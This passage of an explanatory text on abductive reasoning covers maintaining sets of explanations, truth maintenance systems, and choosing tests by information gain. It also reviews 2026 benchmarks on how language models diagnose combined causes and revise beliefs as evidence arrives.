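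Causes can also occur together, as with the dead web page. Suppose a patient has a 90% probability of influenza and, independently, an 80% probability of asthma. No list that adds up to 100% can contain both figures. The doctor can either judge each disease separately or rank the combinations: both diseases at 72%, influenza alone at 18%, asthma alone at 8% and neither at 2%.

In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on simulated patients with one to four diseases at once, so the right answer is a combination of diseases that are all present rather than a list of alternatives. When the models had to question the patient, none found the exact combination in more than 10% of cases. They did better with the full record. On cases built from DDXPlus, the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, was exactly right for 76% of patients with one disease, but only 23% with two,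 4% with three and none with four. The records held enough information to do better, since a simple statistical classifier recovered 79% to 99% of the combinations from them. Telling the models how many diseases to look for did not close the gap.

As the number of diseases rose, the models became more likely to name at least one of them but less likely to name them all. A test that requires only one correct disease would miss this failure.

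The order of the evidence mattered too. When two diseases were equally severe, GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the one whose symptoms came first. When the case opened with symptoms that both diseases share, it found the second disease 51% of the time, up from 37%, but it named both diseases only 32% of the time, up from 27%. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that the models treat diseases as competing explanations, so that a second one has to take support away from the first.

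One possible safeguard is to assume that the leading disease is present and check which findings it leaves unexplained. In CLIMB, every disease has at least one finding of its own, so the unexplained findings would always include one from the second disease. Each patient also has one or two unrelated complaints, which would produce false leads. Outside the benchmark, a second disease may have no finding of its own, and then only a separate test for it can show that it is present.

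## Revising the set when new evidence arrives

A set of explanations needs revising when a new fact arrives or someone retracts an old one. Suppose the user with the dead web page has ruled out three of four causes and then learns that one of the tests was misleading. The user can only tell which causes to restore by knowing why each was ruled out.

### Recording what each explanation rests on

A truth maintenance system, such as the one Jon Doyle described in 1979, is a program that stores every conclusion with its justifications, meaning the facts, rules and assumptions that support it. If one of these is removed, the program withdraws each conclusion left without a justification, then any others that this leaves without one, and so on.

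Doyle's program held one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 handles rival explanations better because it can hold them all at once. It labels each statement with the minimal sets of assumptions under which it is true, and keeps a separate list of assumption sets that contradict the facts, like the conflicts in the faulty circuit.

A simple table is enough for the web page. Suppose another site loads on the laptop, a friend opens the original site, and the provider reports normal service in the user's street.

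| Cause | Evidence against it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Router off | Another site loaded | Ruled out |
| Provider outage | Another site loaded; provider reports normal service | Ruled out |
| Wrong address record | None | Possible |
| Server down | Friend opened the site | Ruled out |

The user then discovers that the second site came from a copy stored on the laptop, and deletes "another site loaded" wherever it appears. "Router off" returns to the list because nothing else counts against it. "Provider outage" stays off because the provider's report still counts against it. The number of possible explanations rises from 1 to 3, because either of the two remaining causes could be acting alone, or both could be acting together. If the user had crossed causes out without recording why, they could not have told whether to restore the router or the outage.

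The record should include rules as well as facts. The friend's success counts against "server down" only if a server outage would affect everyone. If the user learns that the site runs separate servers in different regions, the friend's report remains true but no longer rules out that cause. The record should also separately label causes removed as unnecessary rather than contradicted, since they should return to the list if the fact that replaced them proves false.

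The method depends on accurate records. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on knowledge graphs built by language models, accepts that truth maintenance solved the problem of propagating a retraction when the justifications are correct, but questions whether that holds for a language model's output. It also notes that finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard even with perfect records, because this too is a hitting-set problem.

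### Truth maintenance for language-model agents

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a modern version of the idea on agents that publish software and other products. An agent checks an item once, remembers that it passed, and skips the check next time. In one simulated history, a library passes because the model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent still has a note that the library passed, which was true when written, but nothing links the note to the key.

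Wang and colleagues' Tether system stores each verdict with the exact versions of the things it depends on. Whenever the agent consults its memory, a program follows these links and changes a "passed" to "unsettled" if anything along the chain has failed. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of the items that had failed because of a dependency, compared with 62% for agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts. Agents using Tether also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

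Two features of Tether also apply to explanations. When a verdict loses its support, Tether treats it as unsettled rather than false, because losing a reason to believe something is not evidence against it. Tether also recalculates a verdict's status each time it is read, so the verdict counts as passed again once all its support holds.

A cruder method, cancelling every verdict whenever anything failed, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. The equivalent for explanations would be to discard the list and ask a language model for a new one after each new fact. That would take more work, and the new sample may omit explanations that the old list contained.

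Tether's weak point is the one *Keep Your Receipts* raises. The 0.3% comes from histories in which the user stated the dependencies in the same session as the check. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, the agents published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items. It is therefore best to write down the reasons for keeping or dropping an explanation when making the decision.

### When nothing survives

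If the evidence rules out every explanation, the user can check the record for errors before generating more. Some facts rule out more explanations than others. If a single test is the only evidence against three causes, repeating it takes little work and could restore all three. If the check finds no errors, the user needs new candidates, and can give a model the facts, the failed explanations and the reason each one failed.

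Waiting for the list to become empty is risky, though, because a single wrong explanation may survive. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) instead generates new candidates at every step. It plays a guessing game in which a language model asks questions to identify, for example, a famous person. After each answer, the system keeps the candidates that still fit, prompts the model for a varied batch of new ones, and has the model check each of these against every earlier answer.

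The separate check matters because the tested models, including GPT-4o, regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew. Checking one candidate against one answer is much easier than producing a candidate that fits every answer.

### Choosing the next observation

A good test is one for which the surviving explanations predict different results. The usual measure of a test's value is expected information gain, which Choudhury and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely explanations have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one of eight.

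A test that splits the eight explanations 4 and 4 always leaves four, which reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2, so it yields 1 bit. A test that splits them 7 and 1 isolates a single explanation an eighth of the time and otherwise leaves seven, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so this test yields only about 0.54 bits. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 4.4 tests on average, compared with 3 tests that each halve the set. The split need not be even, since 5 and 3 still yields 0.95 bits.

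These figures assume that each explanation makes a definite prediction. In general, the gain is

information gain = H(result) − average of H(result, given each explanation).

The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the test's result that would remain even if we knew the true explanation. If a test divides eight explanations evenly but gives the wrong result 10% of the time, its gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, slightly less than that of a perfectly reliable test that divides them 7 and 1. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about an unknown famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain, but it is usually clear once we know who the person is, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as uncertain, but it would stay uncertain even if we knew the person's name, so the gain is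 0.01 bits.

Probabilities can change which test is best. The faulty circuit had four minimal diagnoses: {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. An engineer could next measure the output of multiplier M2, which should be 6 under the first two and 4 under the others. If all four were equally likely, this measurement would yield 1 bit of information. Measuring M1's output would yield 0.81 bits, because that output should be 4 only under {M1}. But if each component fails independently 1% of the time, the two single-fault diagnoses account for about 99% of the four's combined probability. Measuring M2 then yields about 0.08 bits and measuring M1 about 1 bit.

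The language model in BED-LLM proposes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest estimated gain. This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the model simply ask its own questions. This increase also includes the effect of checking candidates against earlier answers. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific experiments without needing a full probability model. While its confidence is low, it keeps the whole set of hypotheses and selects experiments on which they disagree.

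When tests are chosen by information gain, a test for which every listed explanation predicts the same result yields 0 bits and is never chosen. Yet an unexpected result on that test would rule out every explanation on the list and show that the list was incomplete. It therefore makes sense to occasionally test a prediction that all the explanations share, especially when the test requires few resources.

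### What models ask

Five tasks in AbductionBench, four on medical diagnosis and one on cloud computing failures, let the model choose what to find out next. Another language model judged whether each question or action was relevant to the correct answer. Salimi and colleagues found that the share of relevant actions fell over an episode for all eight models, including from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

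Part of this decline arises because the later figures mostly describe harder or less successful cases. An easy case that a model solves after four questions, for example, is not counted in the figure for the tenth. Some decline would therefore appear even if no model's questions got worse within an episode.

Only 35% of episodes began with a relevant action. Of those, 39.7% ended with the right answer, compared with 16.6% of the rest. A good first question may help, but a model that already understands the case is also likely to ask better questions. Relevance to the correct answer also differs from information gain. If a patient has either a heart attack or one of several lung diseases, a scan that rules out all the lung diseases is very informative, but a judge who knows the answer is a heart attack might call it irrelevant.

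### What models do with evidence that arrives in stages

AbductionBench also has a task in which the model doesn't choose what evidence it sees. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns, and after each turn it must name the group responsible. Eight models attempted 50 cases each. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. In seven episodes, the model's first answer was wrong and its final answer was right, and in two the first was right and the final was wrong.

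Keeping an answer is correct when the answer is right, but few of these episodes fit that case. The final scores imply that 79 episodes ended with the right answer, so 74 must have begun with the right answer and 326 with a wrong one. Only about 2% of those 326 ended with the right answer. Of the 314 episodes without any change, at least 242 were wrong throughout.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation. The figures are also consistent with the models not knowing the responsible group well enough to name it, in which case they couldn't recover however willing they were to revise. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help separate the two explanations, because a model that then named the right group would have shown that it could use the later evidence. Changing answers more often did not help. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed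 its answer in 48% of episodes and never found the right group.

The test conditions also made revision hard to see. The researchers switched off the models' internal reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, and ran each case once. The model had to name a single group, so its confidence could have fallen from 90% to 55% without changing the recorded answer. That drop would be the important result for someone maintaining a set of explanations.

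*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoided the problem of background knowledge by using invented words and a program that works out the right answer after every turn. A conversation might establish that things of one kind normally have some property, then add an exception. Sadhu and colleagues compared the model's accuracy after it had said "yes" and a new fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the new fact undermined it. They call the difference the bias gap and treat it as a measure of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits a belief and resist evidence that doesn't.

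The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly on only 3.5% of the turns that undermined its answer. GPT-5-mini identified the new fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but judged the conclusion correctly on only 20% of those turns.

Both kinds of turn begin with a "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would produce a large gap without favouring its own beliefs. The model normally answered whether the conclusion held before it assessed the effect of the new fact, and reversing this order raised the gap for one Gemma model from about zero to 0.26. The gap also varied by task. GPT-5.1's was 0.94 on rules with exceptions but 0.25 on properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories.

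Other tests found the opposite error. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models first chose the right candidate. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score and the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and the answer should stand. Some models seemed to treat the loss of priority as disqualification and chose among the other candidates.

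Asking for brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tasks when the models answered directly. A truth maintenance system would not make this mistake, because it keeps a conclusion that still has another justification.

So models sometimes keep an answer they should drop, and sometimes drop one needlessly. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. Park and colleagues told the model to withdraw a statement that named the chosen candidate, which may have sounded like a request to change the answer. In DERELAB, the model had to infer that a new fact undermined the conclusion.

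The order of the evidence can also matter. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same piece of evidence can move a model's stated belief further when it comes first. A user can test for this by presenting the same facts in a different order in a new session. If the ranking of the explanations changes, it depends on something besides the evidence.

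Models that can reason at length do better. In DERELAB, switching on extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions from 0.67 to 0.01. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' updated probabilities with those from Bayes' rule on tasks such as classifying an invented protein from a series of experiments. Models without reasoning broke Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they could also approximate cases that have no exact formula.

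Filbry and colleagues chose an error measure that penalises discarding a valid hypothesis more than keeping one that has been ruled out, which suits a set that must stay complete. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probabilities to the model's. Suppose four explanations are equally likely and a model drops one. The error is about 2.9. If the model instead keeps four equally likely explanations when only three are still possible, the error is about 0.29.

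GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and still had a gap of 0.67 on rules with exceptions, so reasoning doesn't guarantee good revision. Classifying an invented protein is easier than most real problems in one respect, because the researchers supply the full list of hypotheses. Results are mixed in medicine, where nobody supplies exact probabilities. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested predictions of whether a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The predictions moved in the right direction, and stronger evidence moved them further in over 97% of cases, but worsening and improving signs of similar strength had unequal effects.

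### Repairing a rule with an exception

Sometimes the new evidence contradicts the background knowledge itself. One remedy is to keep the contradicted rule and add an exception, but this requires deciding how broad the exception should be.

In ABD, Batzoglou gives language models several small worlds in which the objects break a general rule, such as "every patient has a doctor, unless the patient is exceptional". The model has to write one definition of "exceptional" that repairs the rule in every world, using only certain properties and relations. Declaring everyone exceptional always works, so the score also counts how many exceptions the definition makes beyond the minimum.

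The 600 problems handle missing facts in three ways. In 195 problems, nothing is missing. In 243, some facts are unknown, and a repair is valid if it works for at least one way of filling the gaps. In the other 162, a repair must work for every way of filling them. Batzoglou tested each repair on the worlds in the prompt, then on five new ones. The table gives results for six of the eleven models, in versions from early 2026.

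| Model | Valid on given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Extra exceptions per given world | Size of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99% | 62% | 1.05 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 70% | 1.30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 1.55 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 82% | 1.51 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 0.42 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72% | 65% | 1.84 | 11 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its definitions were long and fitted to the particular objects in the prompt, and most of them failed on new worlds. Across the models, valid definitions no longer than Batzoglou's reference definition remained valid on new worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones.

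Repairs failed in different ways depending on how the problem treated missing facts. When no facts were missing, 87% of Opus 4.6's repairs still worked on new worlds, but they made about 1.3 more unnecessary exceptions per world. When a repair had to work for every way of filling in the missing facts, only 49% worked on new worlds.

The counts of extra exceptions probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Batzoglou's minimum allows a different choice of exceptions in each world, so possibly no single definition can match it. ABD supplies all its evidence at once, so it tests whether a model can repair a rule but not whether it will abandon an earlier repair.

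*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates the question of scope with a theory that all birds fly and a penguin that doesn't. Exempting only that penguin leaves the theory wrong about the next one. Exempting all birds gives up correct predictions about sparrows. Exempting all penguins avoids both problems.

The benchmark takes its facts from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. Of its 336 test problems, 150 require the solver to supply a missing fact, 150 a missing rule, and 36 an exception that removes one prediction without changing the others. A program recalculates the theory's predictions after each answer, so any repair that works gets credit.

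The test was too easy in the respect that mattered most, because an exception that named only the observed case was enough to pass. Simple symbolic repairs solved all 336 problems, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol with both styles of prompt. Of the other four models' 1,054 failures, 652 broke the required answer format, 366 ran into the length limit, and only 36 were properly formed answers that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 problems with one style of prompt and all 336 with the other, so its failures don't measure its ability to revise a theory.

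Cooper and colleagues have designed a stricter version, which requires the exception to cover certain other cases and exclude others, but they have not yet run it on models. The problems in this version specify the exception's intended scope, which a single real-world observation does not. A user who has seen one flightless penguin should therefore keep all three exceptions as candidates and look for a case where their predictions differ. A second penguin would test whether the exception extends beyond the first, and a sparrow would test whether it extends to all birds.
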